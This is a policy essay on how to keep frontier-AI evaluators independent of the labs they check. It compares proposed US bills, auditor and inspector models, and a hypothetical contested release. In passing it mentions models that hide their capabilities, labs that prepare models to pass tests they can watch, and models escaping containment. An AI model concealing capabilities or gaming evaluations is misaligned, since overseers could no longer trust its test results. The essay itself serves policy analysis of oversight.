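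The developer would choose its verifier from those licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the verifier loses that independence, or if models it has verified lack adequate protection. In the second case, the verifier can keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out, which gives verifiers a good reason to put warnings in writing.

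Other parts of the bill would make it harder for a developer to manage its verifier:

- The verifier sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first.
- The developer must provide unredacted records and access to staff, and the verifier must describe in its report any important limit on what it could see.
- The verifier decides how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months.
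- The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, which resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, though the bill does not require a different verifier to do it.

A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model, at first for up to 45 days, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The verifier itself has no power to stop a model.

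The bill does much less about dismissal. Its sections on auditors and verifiers do not stop a developer from replacing a strict one with another that also qualifies. A verifier that earns $5 million a year from a lab and hopes to keep the contract for ten years has $50 million at stake, even if no single payment depends on its findings. The Under Secretary could address this in the conflict-of-interest rules the bill calls for. The bill bans tying pay to results only for auditors, and the Under Secretary could also extend that ban to verifiers.

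Lawsuits would put little pressure on verifiers either. If a model that a licensed verifier had assessed caused a disaster, victims could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations might accept the work without this immunity, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But it leaves loss of the licence as the main penalty for a careless assessment, and that depends on the Under Secretary. The Commerce Secretary appoints that official, and the bill gives the post no fixed term.

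Trahan has since put forward a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other federal proposals. The revised bill still relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan has said the two are still talking.

### Approval before release, and officials inside labs

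Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would require a developer to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). His bill relies on independent verification organisations to do the testing.

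Requiring approval gives the government the final decision, but the evidence for that decision comes from the verifier. An official who sees only a favourable report has little basis for refusing, so it still matters who chooses the verifier.

Under the SAFE AI Act draft, government officials would work inside AI companies, much as resident inspectors work at nuclear plants, and would test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The government would set the safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight.

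Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. They were still asking experts for advice on the text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). By early December they had a discussion draft. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, which would be mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately.

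In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also supports a government testing role. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that she included one in principles she released in October. She may have more influence over which bills advance once Democrats control the Senate.

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published Anthropic's draft bill, which the company had been circulating among lawmakers. The draft would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that a lab could pay its evaluator if the payment did not depend on the result.

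The FRONTIER Act has the same rule on payment for its auditors, and differs from Anthropic's draft mainly in who may do the work. Anthropic's draft does not license evaluators, who can certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. This happened in Gujarat when plants chose their own auditors. Supporters of verifiers expect competition to improve the work. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that backed the FRONTIER Act. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he said he wants a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes".

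Both could be right about different markets. If the customer is a lab that wants a quick approval, evaluators will compete to provide one. Licensing sets a minimum standard, and a verifier that is too lenient risks losing its licence. But licensed verifiers can still differ in strictness, and the lab can choose the most lenient.

A strict evaluator would also have less influence under Anthropic's draft. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

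Hashim thinks some parts of the draft, including those on company security and models that escape containment, are better than the FRONTIER Act. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording that overrides state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. No member of Congress had introduced the draft when Politico published it.

Labs would still choose their evaluators under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft. Only the SAFE AI Act draft would clearly take that choice away, because the government would presumably hire, pay and dismiss its own staff.

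| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who can end the work | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice | The developer | Donors or the developer | The developer | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The developer, from licensed verifiers | The developer | The developer, or the government by revoking the licence | Introduced in the House in July 2026, since revised |
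| Anthropic's draft | The developer, from registered evaluators | The developer may pay | Presumably the developer | Private draft, under revision |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The government | The government | The government | Discussion draft |

The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act both use verifiers, but using verifiers does not determine who selects them. A regulator could assign each lab a verifier at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat, or let the lab choose one from a list.

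According to Leicht, a few states, including California, also adopted the verifier approach in 2026. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing their own outside audit and verification requirements on developers. The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act draft and the revised FRONTIER Act would all leave stronger state laws in force. If Congress passed one of them, a lab could have to satisfy both a state verifier and a federal one.

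### Leicht's case for outsiders

Leicht wants the government to secure permanent access to labs for outside evaluation organisations. A few of their staff would work at each lab, read its internal messages and logs, and question its executives. He thinks testing finished models is not enough, because some of the most dangerous decisions come earlier, such as how to set up a training run. The same organisations would also investigate incidents.

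He gives several reasons for preferring them to officials. First, he thinks the government has too few skilled people, while outside evaluators are among the best in their field and can hire quickly. Second, several parts of the government are competing to control AI policy. If the Commerce Department builds a team of evaluators and the Treasury then takes over, the team may lose its role. An outside organisation could work for whichever department wins.

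Leicht also thinks rapport with the labs matters. Evaluators already know the labs' safety teams and understand how they talk, including when they are joking. He expects that a team's online chat would go quiet if someone from the National Security Agency joined it. An evaluator who relies only on formal documents may miss a doubt that a researcher would mention over lunch.

Leicht's last reason for using outside evaluators is that they would keep labs further from political control. Officials with daily access to a lab could pass its secrets to politicians or put pressure on its staff. He compares this arrangement to the Chinese Communist Party's practice of placing its people inside companies. Outside evaluators would stand between the government and the lab. They could inform officials and check whether a lab had done what the government asked, but would have no authority to give orders.

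Leicht would prefer a law but doubts that Congress will act in time, so he suggests that the White House tell the labs what access it expects. After an incident, an official could call OpenAI's chief executive and ask him to let in a particular evaluator. Leicht expects labs to agree because they fear what might happen if they refuse, and he admits that this way of governing is "not precisely constitutional".

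This weakens his argument about political distance. If an evaluator can enter a lab only because the White House asked, it has reason to stay on good terms with the White House. And if the administration would rather not know about a danger, it can choose not to ask for an evaluation. Leicht accepts that his plan gives much discretion to whoever is in power, but considers it better than leaving the labs alone.

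Leicht also accepts that familiarity with a lab makes an evaluator less likely to oppose it. He thinks this is a bigger problem today, while labs can refuse evaluation, and that evaluators could be more adversarial once the government required evaluation. That would help, but a lab could still prefer a friendly evaluator. The law already required company audits when Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts. Leicht's plan doesn't settle who would choose the evaluator. In one of his examples the White House names the evaluator, while in another it asks for a report from "whoever their embedded auditor is".

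Leicht expects some social capture to remain even with the right incentives. He suggests moving evaluators between labs and creating more organisations, but concludes that the government would still have to oversee the evaluators. It would therefore need some experts of its own, and the scarcity of such experts was one of his reasons for using outsiders. He calls this an open problem, though he thinks overseeing evaluators is easier than overseeing the training of a frontier model.

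### The case for government staff

The simplest argument for having officials evaluate labs is that a lab could not replace them, just as a nuclear plant cannot replace its resident inspectors. A ban on tying evaluators' payment to results would not give them this protection from the lab.

The small number of labs also makes the task more manageable for a government. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a plan that relied on private assessors, noted that there were only about five frontier labs. At that scale, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing. A market for AI evaluators would depend on a handful of very powerful clients, rather than the thousands over which a market for company auditors can spread its costs. An evaluator with three clients could lose a third of its income if one left.

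Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should check AI labs first, because no independent private market for doing so exists yet and one will probably take time to develop. This would also give officials experience they could later use to judge private evaluators, since a licensing office that has never tested a model may struggle to recognise a poor testing plan.

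But a law does not guarantee skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology thought that the requirement for assessment before release, in the plan it reviewed, would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. If five labs released models in the same month and the office could test only two, it would have to delay the others or let them through with little scrutiny. Labs also pay their best researchers far more than civil servants earn. Leicht describes CAISI's people as talented and committed, but doubts that the office has the administration's full trust.

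Politicians may also misuse evaluators who answer to them. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote such a cautious bill because a "capricious executive branch" had targeted the company. An administration in a dispute with a lab could use its evaluators to delay that lab's models, or have them treat a favoured rival leniently. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress would struggle to protect the head of a testing agency from dismissal.

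The government could also pay outside evaluators. Leicht suggests contracting with them or turning some into federally funded research centres, which are private organisations that work mainly for the government. Such an evaluator could keep its own staff and pay scales without depending on a lab for money. But it would depend on the government's budget, and an administration could refuse to renew its contract.

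### Few evaluators, with close ties

Very few organisations can do this work. Leicht thinks METR comes closest to being able to both work permanently inside a lab and investigate incidents, and that Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, is approaching that ability. A few others do narrower work, and some have organised as the AI Evaluators Forum. The six companies in the White House accord have agreed to engage outside auditors by the end of 2026. Commercial firms can check paperwork and security controls, but few can judge whether a model is hiding what it can do.

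Even if a regulator chose evaluators instead of the labs, it would have few to choose from. If METR had a conflict of interest at one lab, there might be only one suitable replacement. Rotating evaluators would be hard for the same reason, and a regulator would be reluctant to punish a careless evaluator if that left several labs without one. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on the number of licensed verifiers, their capacity and their independence from the industry.

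METR has relied on donations and has said that it does not accept payment from labs for its evaluations, though labs have given it free access to models and computing credits. A lab therefore cannot punish METR by withholding a fee, but METR still needs the lab's permission to see its models. Donors can have interests too. Apollo, for example, has received grants from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. The foundation's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. An accounting firm with a similar link to a client would have to examine it carefully, though the link does not show that Apollo favours Anthropic.

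Evaluators also recruit from the same small group of people as the labs. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Many researchers in the field know each other through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers. Open Philanthropy grew out of the same movement. Leicht jokes that the National Security Agency's experts have never been to Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley where many AI safety researchers work. He thinks knowing that world helps evaluators understand a lab. But it could equally make them slow to accuse friends who work there.

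Some critics worry instead that people from effective altruism will exaggerate the dangers. In 2024 some employees of the US standards agency reportedly threatened to resign over plans to give Paul Christiano a senior post at its new AI safety institute, the forerunner of CAISI. They feared that his links to the movement would compromise the institute's objectivity. Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and founded the research centre where METR began, got the post. The episode shows that hiring evaluators as officials does not end the dispute over their ties, because the government recruits from the same group.

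An evaluator biased towards alarm might overstate the danger of AI in general, and one with friends at a lab might trust that lab too much. One organisation could make both mistakes. Publishing methods and letting a second team repeat the tests could expose either. Excluding everyone who has worked at a lab would address only the misplaced trust, and would also exclude many of the people who know how to do the tests.

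The FRONTIER Act leaves this choice to the Under Secretary, who would decide how much independence from the industry a verifier needs. The largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with capacity to take on a client. A definition of independence that no organisation could meet would therefore unintentionally keep this duty from ever taking effect.

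## Where each precedent carries over to AI labs and where it fails

A hypothetical case can show how the four precedents would work at an AI lab. The lab plans to release a new model in ten days. The head of safety objects in writing that the model could help an amateur break into hospital computer networks and that the safeguards against this are too weak. The chief executive, who hired her and sets her pay, wants to keep the date because a rival is about to release a similar model.

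If an overseer objects to a model's release at a lab with no special rules, the chief executive can overrule her that afternoon and dismiss her the next day. The lab can still release the model on schedule, and nobody outside the company has to learn of her objection.

### Auditors

A lab could copy the audit committee without waiting for Congress. Independent directors would hire an external auditor for the lab's safety controls, set the auditor's fee and decide whether to keep it. The executives who want to release a model would no longer choose who checks it. Alphabet and Meta are listed companies, so their independent directors already do this for the financial accounts. The board committee in the White House accord lacks this power, but a company could add it to the committee's charter.

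Auditors of AI safety mostly lack the kind of rules that financial auditors use to check a company's accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares a system card, the document in which a lab describes a new model's properties and risks, to a financial statement, and the lab's safeguards to a company's internal controls. The comparison fits the auditor's task, which is to read confidential records and tell outsiders whether the company's public claims are true. But accounting rules specify what to count as revenue, while no settled rules specify what to put in a system card. Brundage and colleagues find that labs' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify.

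Auditors also need to know how large an error must be before it matters, which accountants call materiality. A $1 million mistake would not change many investors' view of a company that earns $10 billion a year. But if an auditor found that a model's safeguards fail in 1 of every 2,000 attempts at misuse, when the lab had reported 1 in 5,000, there would be no agreed way to decide whether the misstatement was serious. Labs also keep changing their models, so a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

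An auditor can still check a lab against its own policy or against the law. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The first level roughly matches the best current practice, and the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. The second requires more access and examines the whole company. An auditor could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Financial auditors also have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, despite more than a century of practice.

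A group of AI evaluators has published a first standard, AEF-1. It bars payment that depends on an audit's results and requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence on a lab. These rules help settle how an evaluator should deal with a lab, but they do not set how safe a model has to be.

The small number of labs makes familiar independence rules hard to apply. Under a common benchmark in other fields, a client threatens an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An AI auditor paid equally by five labs, with no other clients, would get 20% of its fees from each. It could take on other clients, or regulators could set a higher limit, which would let the auditor depend more on each lab for income.

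Founders who control their companies also weaken the audit committee. The SEC's rule would keep Mark Zuckerberg off Meta's, but he has enough votes to decide who can sit on it.

In the hypothetical case, an independent auditor would give the head of safety little direct help. The chief executive could still overrule or dismiss her. If the board committee had a confidential complaints procedure, as audit committees must, she could take her objection to the directors, who could pass it to the auditor. But an auditor who visits once a year would probably need more than ten days to test her claim, and could then only report on it. The release would go ahead unless the directors intervened. An audit committee has power over the auditor but not over the company's products, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can halt a model.

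### Inspectors general

The inspector general's office would be most useful if the US government built a frontier model itself, perhaps inside the Defense Department. A secret project would have no customers, journalists or university researchers to test the model and find its faults. An office inside the project with a legal right to its records might be the only independent check on it.

The President would choose and could dismiss the inspector general, but would also decide whether to build and use the model, and so would be one of the people the inspector general most needed to check. Notifying Congress would help only if members objected strongly enough to make the President reconsider. The defense secretary's power to block reviews on national security grounds could also cover much of a military AI project.

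At a private lab, the founder or chief executive would appoint the overseer, as the President does for many inspectors general, and would have the same conflict of interest. The rules on removing inspectors general would transfer better. Congress could require a lab to tell a regulator 30 days before removing its head of safety, and to give specific reasons. It could also make the deputy the default replacement, so that the chief executive could not give the job to a product manager during the week of a release.

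These rules might be stronger at a lab than in government. *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned officials who exercise the President's executive power. Lab employees don't exercise that power, so the ruling would not stop Congress from requiring a lab to have good cause to dismiss its head of safety. A lab could fairly object that it might need to remove someone who is incompetent or leaks secrets in less than a month. A rule could let it suspend that person immediately, as long as the deputy took over and the lab told the regulator why.

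If the model in the hypothetical case belonged to a government project and the objector were its inspector general, the 30-day notice requirement would prevent the President from lawfully dismissing her in the ten days before release. But the President might put her on leave, as Judge Reyes suggested in the case of the dismissed inspectors general.

Congress could also learn of her objection before the release. Under the Inspector General Act, when an inspector general reports a particularly serious or flagrant problem, the agency's head must send the report to Congress within seven days. If she reported on the first day, members would have at least three days to call the White House or threaten the project's budget. They could not pass a law in that time, and she has no power to stop the release, so the model would still come out if the President wanted it to.

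### Resident inspectors

A government inspector who worked at a lab could question early decisions as researchers made them, such as which behaviour to reward during training and when to let colleagues use the unfinished model for their work. An evaluator who first sees the model ten days before release cannot undo those decisions.

Brundage and colleagues note that a model can cause harm even if the lab never releases it, and that outside assessors typically cannot see how labs use their models internally. Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that government supervisors could discover new abilities before the public knows of them. Wills uses "supervision" to mean giving officials wide powers to gather information and discretion over how to act on it.

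Several writers reject comparisons between AI and nuclear technology. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that a nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that tens of firms in many countries develop AI, which makes its spread much harder to limit than that of nuclear weapons.

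These criticisms are mainly about international control, so they apply less to resident inspectors. An inspector at an American lab does not have to stop anyone abroad from building a model, and a government could easily afford a few inspectors at each of about five labs. But the critics are right that such inspectors would do nothing about a dangerous model from a company outside their reach.

A more serious difference is that nuclear engineers understand reactors much better than AI researchers understand their models. A plant inspector can compare the flow through a safety pump with a written limit, but a lab inspector would often have to rely on judgement. That would make it harder for a supervisor to tell a lenient inspector from a sensible one.

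Inspectors also need an agency with the legal power to act on what they find. Wills suggests a law that forbids certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepts supervision. Supervisors could then delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. The longer article behind this proposal, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets three conditions for giving officials so much discretion: no other kind of regulation could achieve the goal, the goal must be important enough to outweigh the risks of discretion, and supervision must be able to achieve it. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three.

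The third condition is the most doubtful in the United States because it depends on staff. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, so a government can hire for this work. They write that CAISI, its American counterpart, has substantially fewer resources. Wills admits that labs pay much more than governments, but thinks some talented people would accept lower pay in return for public service and the authority to make decisions.

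*Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes a way round government pay limits. The labs would fund a self-regulatory organisation, which could pay market wages. Its board would include a seat for each lab and independent directors approved by a government agency, and labs could lend researchers to help write the audit rules. The paper accepts that the industry might capture such a body, but argues that technology companies already shape AI policy through private lobbying and that a formal process would at least be public.

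That may improve how the rules get written, but it is a poor way to employ inspectors, because the labs would have votes on the board of the inspectors' employer. Leicht thinks a well-designed version could work, but reports that many observers expect such a body to have little enforcement power, if it is created at all.

A government agency would have to withstand pressure from politicians. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* criticizes a 2025 executive order for telling the NRC to consult the Defense and Energy departments about radiation exposure limits. It argues that both departments have reasons to speed up AI adoption and lack the relevant experience. An agency that inspected AI labs would deal with the same departments, and they would care much more about its decisions than about the NRC's.

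If the hypothetical lab had a resident inspector, the chief executive could dismiss the head of safety but not the inspector. The head of safety could tell the inspector about the danger on the first day. An inspector who had followed the model's training would already be familiar with it and could alert the agency within hours.

The agency might still run out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a proposed federal framework in which the official evaluator could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. A lab could then answer questions slowly until the deadline passed. If every release needed the agency's approval, the agency could stop this model by refusing to approve it, but delays to harmless models would lead labs to press politicians to weaken the rule.

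### Chief risk officers

A lab could follow the bank precedent without creating a new post, because its head of safety is already the equivalent of a chief risk officer. At its next meeting, the board could have her report to a committee of directors as well as to the chief executive. The committee would approve her appointment, pay and dismissal, and she would have to tell it whenever she and the chief executive disagreed about a serious risk. This would cost little, reveal no secrets to outsiders and rely on someone who already knows the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted parts of this structure.

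The board could also repeal these rules at a later meeting. A bank's directors have less freedom to do this, because supervisors can examine the bank and penalise it. Most labs have no such supervisor. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, describes a partial substitute. The law leaves AI companies to design their own risk management, but gives government bodies the power to verify what they say about it. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks. If a lab's published policy promised that the board would approve any dismissal of the head of safety, a state official might be able to check whether the board had done so.

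Directors also have financial reasons to side with the chief executive. Suppose releasing the model on time is worth $300 million to the lab but carries a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, mostly to hospitals and their patients. The expected damage is $500 million, which is more than the release is worth. But if courts would make the lab pay only $5 billion, its own expected cost is $50 million, and its shareholders gain $250 million on average. Directors who serve those shareholders faithfully would approve the release. OpenAI's terms require its directors to put the mission before profit when deciding safety questions, but someone has to enforce those terms.

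With a risk officer's protections, the head of safety would have to take her objection to the board committee, and the chief executive could not dismiss her without the committee's approval. The directors could meet within a day or two and delay the release, so this design could produce a decision faster than the other three. But the chief executive could still overrule her if the committee did nothing. If the directors backed the release, the company would not have to tell anyone outside about the dispute, and she could only accept the decision or resign.

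### Outsiders who know too little

One objection to independent overseers is that outsiders cannot understand a lab well enough to check it, and that its staff will exclude them. Leicht expects staff to exclude government experts, and even evaluators whom developers invite may get only six days to investigate an incident.

Financial auditors may draw a negative conclusion when they cannot get enough evidence. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do the same when a company refuses access to documents without a good reason. Withholding records would then hurt the company, provided that a regulator, an insurer or a large customer takes the audit seriously. No rule can make a researcher share a private doubt, although a confidential reporting channel may help.

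Labs can give outsiders some access to confidential material, though companies also argue that they cannot share their most valuable secrets. METR, for example, has read an unredacted version of a safety document and told the public whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. For more sensitive material, auditors could work on the lab's premises or on lab-monitored devices. But the lab should not be able to watch the tests, because it could then prepare its models to pass them.

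Overseers also need broader knowledge than labs have. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls and evidence, but neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. Each group can hire the other, and the main American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company have begun to offer a joint service that combines a standard security examination with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

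Existing tests of models also have gaps. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, said many focus on performance and omit things like how often a model creates software vulnerabilities (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Someone from outside the AI field may be more likely to notice that a test is missing.

Time is harder to replace. Resident inspectors said they needed one to two years to get to know a nuclear plant, and a lab may release several models in that time. The objection is therefore strong against an annual auditor or a team given six days. It is much weaker against resident inspectors, and it hardly applies to a head of safety. But overseers who know a lab well are also more likely to share its outlook.

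### Overseers who think like the labs

If every qualified candidate shares the labs' outlook, an independent appointer can only choose among people who would reach the same conclusions. Some White House officials and AI executives already consider the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies, according to Curi. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work for METR.

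People who write about oversight move between the same organisations. After working on *Trust but Verify*, one member of its writing group joined Anthropic and one of its advisers joined OpenAI. AI companies and safety officials explain such ties by saying that the field has always been small and close-knit and that people from the labs are well suited to evaluating models, but neither point shows that the ties are harmless.

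In the Gujarat experiment, the same audit firms reported more honestly under the new rules than they did at plants that had hired them. Rules can therefore change what people report without changing their outlook.

Independent appointment can reduce the pressure to bend a judgement, but it cannot correct a mistake that all the candidates share. The auditors in Gujarat presumably knew when they were inventing a reading, whereas an AI evaluator may honestly believe that a model is safe because it passed the tests that everyone in the field trusts. If those tests are wrong, an evaluator appointed and paid by someone else would reach the same conclusion.

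What looks like a shared outlook is partly financial interest, which rules can address. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the labs. Brundage and colleagues would bar an audit's lead from holding shares in the audited lab and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. A ban is hard to apply because many labs are private companies, and former employees may struggle to sell their shares quickly. Where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting people who recently left a lab do narrow technical work under a lead who has no such ties.

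A new team can also notice what the old one missed. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on designing third-party audits of AI, cites a study of company financial audits taken over by a new partner. The study found few benefits overall, but corrections to past accounts became more common in the new partner's first two years. AI has too few evaluators for frequent changes, so regulators may have to recruit from neighbouring fields. A specialist in hospital security may know little about how a lab trains a model, but could judge whether the model in the hypothetical case endangers a hospital.

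Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. Rivals have the skills to do this and would have no reason to be lenient. But they would gain from delaying a competitor and seeing its secrets, and they may share its blind spots about how to test a model. Curi reports that some people think such reviews are unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely.

### What each design still needs

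The table compares what each precedent needs with what exists in the United States in December 2026. The column for inspectors general assumes a state-run AI project, and the other three assume a private lab.

| Condition | External auditor | Inspector general | Resident inspector | Chief risk officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | No agreed measure of how safe is safe enough | Federal law covers waste and misconduct, but not the safety of a model | No written limits like those for a reactor | The lab's own policy, which the lab can rewrite |
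| Qualified people | A few hundred specialists, many with ties to labs | The office would have to recruit from the same group | CAISI has a small staff, and labs pay far more | Labs already employ them |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | The agency would need it by law | Only if the board grants it |
| Legal backing | A voluntary accord | Strong rights to records, but weak protection from removal | A discussion draft in Congress | Some state laws, but no federal rule on the post |
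| Speed in the ten-day case | Too slow, unless the auditor is already at work | Can warn Congress in time | Can alert the agency the same day, but the agency may be slow | Directors can decide within days |
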